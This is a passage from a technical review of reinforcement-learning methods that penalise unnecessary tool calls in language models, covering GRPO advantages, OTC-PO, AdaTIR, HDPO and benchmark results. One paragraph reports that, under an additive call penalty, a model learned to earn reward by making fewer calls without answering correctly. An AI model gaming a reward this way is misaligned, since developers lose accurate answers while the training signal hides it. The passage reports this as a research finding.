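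Labels can go out of date during the training that uses them. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that gives confidence scores called the calculator on 28.8% of the arithmetic questions and got 97.3% right. The original model solved 67.0% without the calculator, so calling it on another 28.8% could have raised its score to at most 95.8%. Unless one of the figures is wrong, training must also have improved the model's direct arithmetic, and some of the calls in its training examples were no longer necessary by the end.

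Zeng and colleagues' pairs should stay valid longer than fixed labels as the model improves, because a correct direct solution remains preferable to one with three calls. The pairs that become outdated are those whose preferred attempt contains a call because no direct attempt had succeeded.

Tool-Light deals with the problem by collecting new attempts from the updated model in every round. The average score peaked at 58.0% after two rounds but fell to 54.1% after five, and efficiency also declined. Chen and colleagues suggest that useful pairs became scarce and the model began to overfit. Every round also draws its pairs from the same questions.

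None of these experiments trained an improved version of a model on its predecessor's labels, so the harm from stale labels is unknown. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost little accuracy when it learned from other models' selections, so stale labels might not reduce accuracy much either. But accuracy is a poor measure of the harm, because an unnecessary Python call usually returns the right number. To check for stale labels, a developer could rerun a few hundred labelled questions on the new model without the tool, and replace the labels if many results had changed.

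## Penalising calls in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores fresh attempts by the current model, whereas prepared examples reflect what a model could do when the examples were made. A developer can discourage unnecessary calls by giving a correct answer a smaller reward the more calls it took. Such methods have removed most calls on school problems with almost no loss of accuracy. On competition problems, where many of the calls are useful, results for accuracy are mixed.

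### Scoring attempts against a group

Most of these methods build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. The model makes a group of attempts, often 16 or 32, and a checker gives each one a reward r. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an attempt's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

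Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets six right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question.

### Scaling the reward by the number of calls

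Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced OTC-PO (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation). They multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of calls m grows:

factor = cos(mπ / (2m + c))

The constant c controls how quickly the factor falls. Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum number of calls, which was 3 for code and 4 for search. With c = 3, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.81 with one, 0.62 with two and 0.50 with three.

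Because the factor multiplies the reward, a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls the model makes. When the researchers added the factor to the reward instead, the model learned to earn reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. A smaller version of this problem remains if developers also reward correct formatting, because a wrong but well-formatted answer then earns more with fewer calls.

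The cosine formula is for PPO, an older algorithm that makes only one attempt at a question in each training step. With GRPO, the researchers can compare attempts. They record n, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far. If n is at least 1, the factor simplifies to

factor = sin(mπ / (m + n)).

For n = 1, correct attempts with one, two and three calls earn rewards of 1, 0.87 and 0.71. A single call therefore does not reduce the reward on a question that the model has never solved without one. If n is 0, the cosine formula applies again.

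The recorded minimum number of calls can be higher than the true minimum. Suppose a model calls Python in 95% of its attempts at a sum and gets 90% of its direct attempts right. A group of 16 attempts then has a 48% chance of containing no correct direct answer, and a group of 32 has a 23% chance. In such a group, an unnecessary call can earn the full reward. Fang and Sun (2026) argue in *AdaTIR* that this bias leaves redundant calls in place.

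Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping the lowest number seen across all of training. But this makes the opposite error more likely. One lucky direct answer permanently sets n to 0, and every later correct attempt with a call loses at least about a fifth of its reward, even if the model nearly always needs the tool for that question.

The table shows their results with code. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of calls in brackets.

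| Model and test | Outcome-only reward | OTC reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.3 (2.2) | 20.0 (1.1) |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 (2.3) | 20.0 (1.1) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 (2.1) | 36.7 (0.7) |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7 (2.1) | 23.3 (0.8) |

Calls fell by half to two thirds. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points in three of the four comparisons. Each drop is one problem out of 30, which is too small to distinguish a real loss from chance. The code experiments used only competition problems, so they don't directly measure unnecessary calls for arithmetic.

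The paper's headline figures, a reduction in calls of up to 68.3% and a rise in tool productivity of up to 215.4%, come from web search. On a set of factual questions, a 7B model's searches fell from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, and its accuracy barely changed (44.9% to 44.6%). A 3B model trained with the same algorithm became less accurate, falling from 40.3% to 35.5% as its searches fell from 1.74 to 1.01. The researchers also changed the search prompt, but not the code prompt, to encourage fewer searches, so the reward may not be the only cause of the reduction.

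### A fixed price for each call

Zeng and colleagues used a simpler reward. A correct answer earns 1, minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer earns −1. A correct answer that uses the limit of 16 calls still earns 0.2. They started from models already given outcome-only training, and used groups of 32 attempts so that each group was more likely to contain a correct solution with few calls.

This penalty is much milder than OTC's. With OTC, one call raises the expected reward only if 0.81 times the success rate with the tool exceeds the success rate without it. With Zeng and colleagues' reward, the success rate with the tool needs to be only about 2.6% higher in relative terms. The table shows the success rate at which one call matches the expected reward of answering directly. The OTC column assumes c = 3 and at least one earlier correct direct answer.

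| Success without the tool | Needed with one call, OTC | Needed with one call, 0.05 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 51.3% |
| 80% | 98.9% | 82.1% |
| 90% | Never worthwhile | 92.3% |
| 99% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

Both rewards favour answering 17 + 25 directly, as they should. But if a model gets a longer sum right 85% of the time in text and 100% of the time with Python, it earns more under OTC by answering in text. That is a large loss of accuracy to avoid running one short program. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that their reward doesn't reduce accuracy, but its conclusion is about an ideal model that gets every answer right.

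The next table compares Zeng and colleagues' models before and after the extra training with the penalty. The cells again give accuracy and calls.

| Test | 7B, outcome-only | 7B, with penalty | 32B, outcome-only | 32B, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 (2.2) | 92.4 (0.3) | 94.1 (0.5) | 94.9 (0.1) |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 (4.5) | 35.8 (2.3) | 56.9 (3.2) | 59.2 (1.5) |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 (8.6) | 24.2 (2.5) | 54.7 (4.1) | 53.3 (1.7) |

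The 7B model's average number of calls over the three tests fell from 5.1 to 1.7. On GSM8K, it stopped making most of its calls without losing accuracy, so almost all of those calls were unnecessary. Its score on AIME 2024 fell by 4.2 points, or ten fewer correct answers in 240 attempts (eight at each of 30 problems). The penalty could have suppressed useful calls, but chance could also plausibly explain the drop. The 32B model gained 2.3 points on the same test.

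Another table in the paper is hard to reconcile with these results. In experiments on the same reward with groups of 8, 16 and 32 attempts, the 7B model averaged 4.8, 5.1 and 4.7 calls, close to the 5.1 averaged by the model trained only for correct answers. Either those runs left out the penalty or it reduced calls far less than the main results suggest, and the paper doesn't say which.

### When every attempt is correct

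Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 + 25 and gets them all right. Two attempts contain no calls, one contains one call, and one contains two. An outcome-only reward gives all four an advantage of zero. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, GRPO gives two of these correct attempts a negative advantage:

| Calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.30 |
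| 2 | 0.90 | −1.51 |

The advantage of −1.51 is almost as strong as the −1.73 for a wrong answer in the earlier group of eight. A smaller penalty wouldn't help. A penalty of 0.0005 per call would shrink both the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation by a factor of 100, so the advantages would stay the same. Lin and Xu's bonus for early calls failed for the same reason.

Fang and Sun call this problem sign reversal. It can also occur when a group contains a wrong answer. In a group of eight attempts, for example, six might be correct with no calls, one correct with four calls, and one wrong, earning zero. The mean reward is then 0.85. The correct attempt with four calls earns 0.80, so its advantage is −0.15.

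A negative advantage for a correct attempt that calls code can be appropriate if the model can solve the sum in text, because the developer wants such attempts to become less likely. But training makes the whole attempt less likely, including any sound reasoning in it, and may do so very strongly. When Fang and Sun trained a 1.5B model with a penalty but no limit on the advantage, the updates suddenly became huge after about 1,100 steps and training collapsed.

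Zeng and colleagues may have avoided the problem on the easiest questions by using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every answer is correct. If their software followed that rule exactly, the penalty never applied to questions the model always solved, and the large drop in calls on GSM8K must have come from training on harder questions.

### Clipping the penalty in AdaTIR

Fang and Sun designed AdaTIR to penalise calls only on questions that the model already solves fairly often. The penalty applies to correct attempts when more than 20% of the group is correct. They use groups of 16, so four correct attempts are enough, and some questions that the model usually gets wrong count as simple.

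The penalty follows a sine curve. As a fraction of the penalty for four calls, the maximum allowed, it is 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two and 0.92 for three. The first call therefore adds the most to the penalty, which encourages the model not to use the tool at all.

AdaTIR calculates one advantage for accuracy and another for efficiency, each over the whole group. For a correct attempt, it combines them as

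A = A(accuracy) + 0.9 · clip(A(efficiency)).

The clip function keeps the efficiency advantage between −L and +L, where L = 0.99 · |A(accuracy)| + 0.0001. Wrong attempts keep their accuracy advantage unchanged.

If the group contains at least one wrong answer, the clipping removes sign reversal. A correct attempt keeps at least 10.9% of its accuracy advantage, minus 0.00009. In a group of 16, the smallest possible accuracy advantage for a correct attempt is 0.26, so its total advantage is always positive.

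If every answer is correct, the accuracy advantage is zero and L shrinks to 0.0001. The four attempts at 17 + 25 then have advantages of +0.00009, +0.00009, −0.00009 and −0.00009. The correct attempts with calls still have negative advantages, but the clipping makes the strongest about 17,000 times weaker than before. Fang and Sun acknowledge this in an appendix.

The model therefore learns almost nothing about avoiding calls from the easiest questions themselves. It must learn mostly from questions that it sometimes gets wrong, then apply the habit to easier ones, and the results suggest that it does. The table compares AdaTIR with an outcome-only reward. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

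| Test | 3B, outcome-only | 3B, AdaTIR | 7B, outcome-only | 7B, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 (1.19) | 87.1 (0.22) | 91.0 (0.83) | 92.8 (0.02) |
| AMC 2023 | 60.2 (2.02) | 58.0 (1.35) | 74.7 (1.44) | 72.3 (1.02) |
| AIME 2024 | 26.3 (2.52) | 29.2 (1.63) | 33.8 (2.02) | 37.1 (1.45) |
| AIME 2025 | 24.2 (2.58) | 23.8 (2.01) | 27.1 (2.01) | 27.3 (1.57) |

On GSM8K, the 7B model went from 0.83 calls per question to 0.02, and its accuracy rose. One question is how much shorter a candle gets between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. if it melts by 2 centimetres an hour. The model trained only for correct answers worked out 8 centimetres in text, then ran a program to confirm it. The AdaTIR model gave the same answer without running a program.

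Both models lost more than two points on AMC 2023. This may be because the 20% threshold is too low, so the penalty applies to problems of medium difficulty where code still helps. The evidence is weak, though, since both models gained about three points on the harder AIME 2024.

AdaTIR had much less effect on web search. A 3B model's searches fell from 1.00 to 0.95 per question, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest that the training was too short and that factual questions often require a search.

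### Unequal call limits

Fang and Sun report that AdaTIR's tool productivity on AIME 2024 is more than 3.6 times OTC's. They write that every method was limited to one call, but their table lists OTC with a limit of three, and the OTC figures match those that Wang and colleagues published for that limit.

The limit makes a large difference by itself. Without any penalty on calls, ToRL, the outcome-only baseline in both papers, produced 0.11 correct answers per call with a limit of three and nearly three times as many, 0.30, with a limit of one.

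A fairer comparison sets each method against the baseline that had the same limit. AdaTIR raised productivity more on AIME 2024 (124%, against 72% for OTC), but OTC raised it more on AIME 2025 (80%, against 43% for AdaTIR). The starting models may also have differed, because Wang and colleagues used a base model and Fang and Sun name an instruction-tuned version. With only 30 problems per test, these results don't establish which method is better.

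### Separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency

The effect of a simple penalty depends on the other answers in the group. With Zeng and colleagues' reward, one extra call lowers the advantage by about 0.05 if half the answers in the group are wrong. In the group of four correct answers to 17 + 25, the same call lowers it by 1.2. It's hard to choose a single penalty that works well in both cases.

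*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HDPO (hierarchical decoupled policy optimisation), which was used to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that works with images and text and can call Python, text search and image search. HDPO calculates the accuracy advantage over the whole group of attempts, as usual. For efficiency, it gives a correct attempt with T calls a score of 1/(T + 1) and compares that score only with those of the other correct attempts. If fewer than two attempts are correct, the efficiency advantage is zero. Training weights accuracy at 1 and efficiency at 0.15.

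In the 17 + 25 example, the weighted advantages would be +0.15 for each of the two direct answers, −0.11 for the attempt with one call and −0.19 for the attempt with two. HDPO therefore also gives some correct answers negative advantages. These negative advantages are much weaker than with a plain penalty but, unlike AdaTIR's, still large enough for the model to learn something from easy questions.

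Comparing only correct attempts also avoids penalising useful calls. Suppose a model attempts a long multiplication 16 times. The 12 attempts that call Python once are correct, and the four that answer directly are wrong. Each correct attempt has an accuracy advantage of 0.58, which HDPO leaves unchanged because all the correct attempts made the same number of calls.

AdaTIR includes the wrong attempts, which have no penalty, when it calculates efficiency. The correct attempts therefore look inefficient by comparison, and their advantage drops from 0.58 to about 0.06. The model would still learn to call Python for such questions, because the wrong attempts keep an advantage of −1.73, but the direct encouragement to do so would be much weaker.

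Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with standard GRPO to 2% with HDPO. Metis scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than a version trained only for accuracy on five tests that involve images. The accuracy-only version used the same training data, from which the researchers had filtered out many examples of needless tool use. Their system prompt tells the model not to use tools to confirm what it already knows. If the 98% comes from that version, the filtering and the prompt were not enough to prevent frequent tool use without a change to the reward.

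Increasing the efficiency weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy on all five tests, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that too much pressure suppresses useful calls. However, they seem to have compared the weights on the same tests they use for the final results, which makes the best-scoring weight look better than it is.

Metis is only indirect evidence about unnecessary calls for arithmetic, because mathematics and general reasoning made up 19% of the questions in its reinforcement learning, and an unnecessary call may instead crop an image that the model could already read.

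### A bonus that stops when calls become common

Some models need an incentive to use code at all. In *AIR*, Han, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B image-and-text model on mathematics problems, and it wrote no code when they rewarded only correct answers and formatting. This is an exception to the argument that outcome-only rewards encourage overuse.

The reward included a bonus of up to 0.5 for code that ran successfully. The bonus applied only while the share of attempts in a group that used code stayed within set limits, which differed for correct and wrong answers. A bonus that required a correct answer produced very little code, so attempts with wrong answers could also earn it.

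When the share of solutions with code rose from about 10% to 70%, average accuracy on six tests increased only from 48.8% to 49.0%. When nearly every attempt used code, training became unstable and collapsed after about 750 steps.

The final AIR model averaged 49.2% on the six tests, compared with 47.9% for the same starting model trained by GRPO without tools. Code may have contributed to that gap, but the AIR model also learned from 1,500 prepared solutions before reinforcement learning.

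### Useful calls that a penalty removes

A simulation illustrates how a penalty can be too strong. In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a student report from Stanford, Srinivasan trained a network with about 6,000 parameters, which isn't a language model, to choose between answering and calling simulated tools. Its chances of success without a tool were fixed at 90% for easy tasks, 50% for medium ones and 10% for hard ones. Calling the right tool raised each to about 100%.

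With no penalty, the network made 1.29 calls per task and got 99.8% right. At a penalty of 0.10 per call, it stopped using tools on easy tasks but kept using them on the others, which gave the best balance of accuracy and tool use. At 0.50, it used them only on hard tasks. At 1.0, it made no calls, even on tasks where they were useful, and its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

Some of AdaTIR's remaining errors seem to occur because the model didn't call the tool when it would have helped. Fang and Sun sorted the failures of the outcome-only model and the AdaTIR model by cause, leaving out problems that both had failed. With AdaTIR, the share due to not using the tool rose from 33% to 92% on GSM8K and from 8% to 27% on AIME. In one such failure, the model reasoned without code about a game in which players take one or four tokens from a pile. It misjudged the position with three tokens and then inferred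 the wrong pattern for piles of up to 2,024, all of which a short program could have checked.

The 92% is less serious than it sounds because the 7B model gets only 7.2% of GSM8K attempts wrong. Missing calls can therefore explain failures in at most about 6.6% of all attempts, and the model's total number of errors fell. A model that almost never calls Python will make nearly all its errors without Python, whatever causes them. The change on AIME is more worrying because the tool is more useful there, although the share of failures caused by confusing tool output fell from 58% to 38%.

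AdaTIR also measures difficulty with the tool available, so a multiplication that the model always solves with Python and never solves in text counts as simple. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models on image tasks, comes closer to measuring whether the model needs the tool. It reduces the reward for a correct answer with code only if an attempt without code in the same group was also correct. A single lucky direct answer can still make a useful call look unnecessary, as in OTC. *ToolVision* (2026), which also covers image tools, compares attempts with and without tools before reinforcement learning begins. It then rewards successful tool use only on questions where the tools helped in that comparison.

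Another approach is to allow more calls for tasks that require more. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which covers general tool use, allows six calls without penalty on a task whose reference solution makes four. When the reference solution makes no calls, the model earns a reward only if it makes none. This last rule suits simple sums well, provided the reference solution reflects what the trained model can do.

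The timing of the penalty may also matter. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned where they help. Zeng and colleagues prevented this by adding the penalty after ordinary training. HDPO has a similar effect, because its efficiency advantage is zero until the model gets at least two attempts in a group right.

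All the language models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Wang and colleagues' 7B model searched more often than their 3B model, and they argue from this that overuse gets worse as models grow. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Zeng and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, where their 32B model made far fewer calls than their 7B model before the penalty. None of these papers tests a much larger model, though a penalty might well help one, since GPT-5.5 also overuses its calculator.

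### Taking the tool away after training

A model that makes fewer calls after being penalised for them may have become better at reasoning in text, or it may only have stopped calling a tool it never needed. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their main evidence is individual examples and scores with the tool available, and these can't show which explanation is correct.

Fang and Sun ran a more direct test by blocking all calls. When a model tried to run code, it received a message that the code had not run and an instruction to continue reasoning. With calls blocked, AdaTIR scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained with an outcome-only reward. They conclude that AdaTIR had internalised some of the reasoning it previously did with tools.

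There are at least two other possible explanations. The outcome-only model had learned to run code, so it may have used part of its response to write programs that never ran. It may also have lost some of its ability to work in text, as Bai and colleagues' model did after reinforcement learning with code. AdaTIR could then have done better only because it lost less of that ability. A better test would include the model before reinforcement learning and a model trained on the same problems without Python.

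Wang and colleagues report results for a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning without tools. It scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025, while the OTC model scored 36.7% and 23.3%. The gap on the 2025 test is five problems out of 30. The OTC model averaged less than one call per problem, but it probably still depended on Python for some of its correct answers.

AdaTIR's ordinary GSM8K result is nearly a test of school arithmetic without the tool, because the 7B model made only 0.02 calls per question. It scored 92.8%, so at least 90.8% of its attempts must have been correct without a call. The trained model can clearly do the arithmetic itself, but it's much less clear that it learned this from the training. Fang and Sun measured 61.9% for the original Qwen2.5-7B without tools, which would mean a large improvement. Zeng and colleagues' results imply 91.6% for the same model.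 If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the model could already do the arithmetic, and the training mainly stopped it from using Python.
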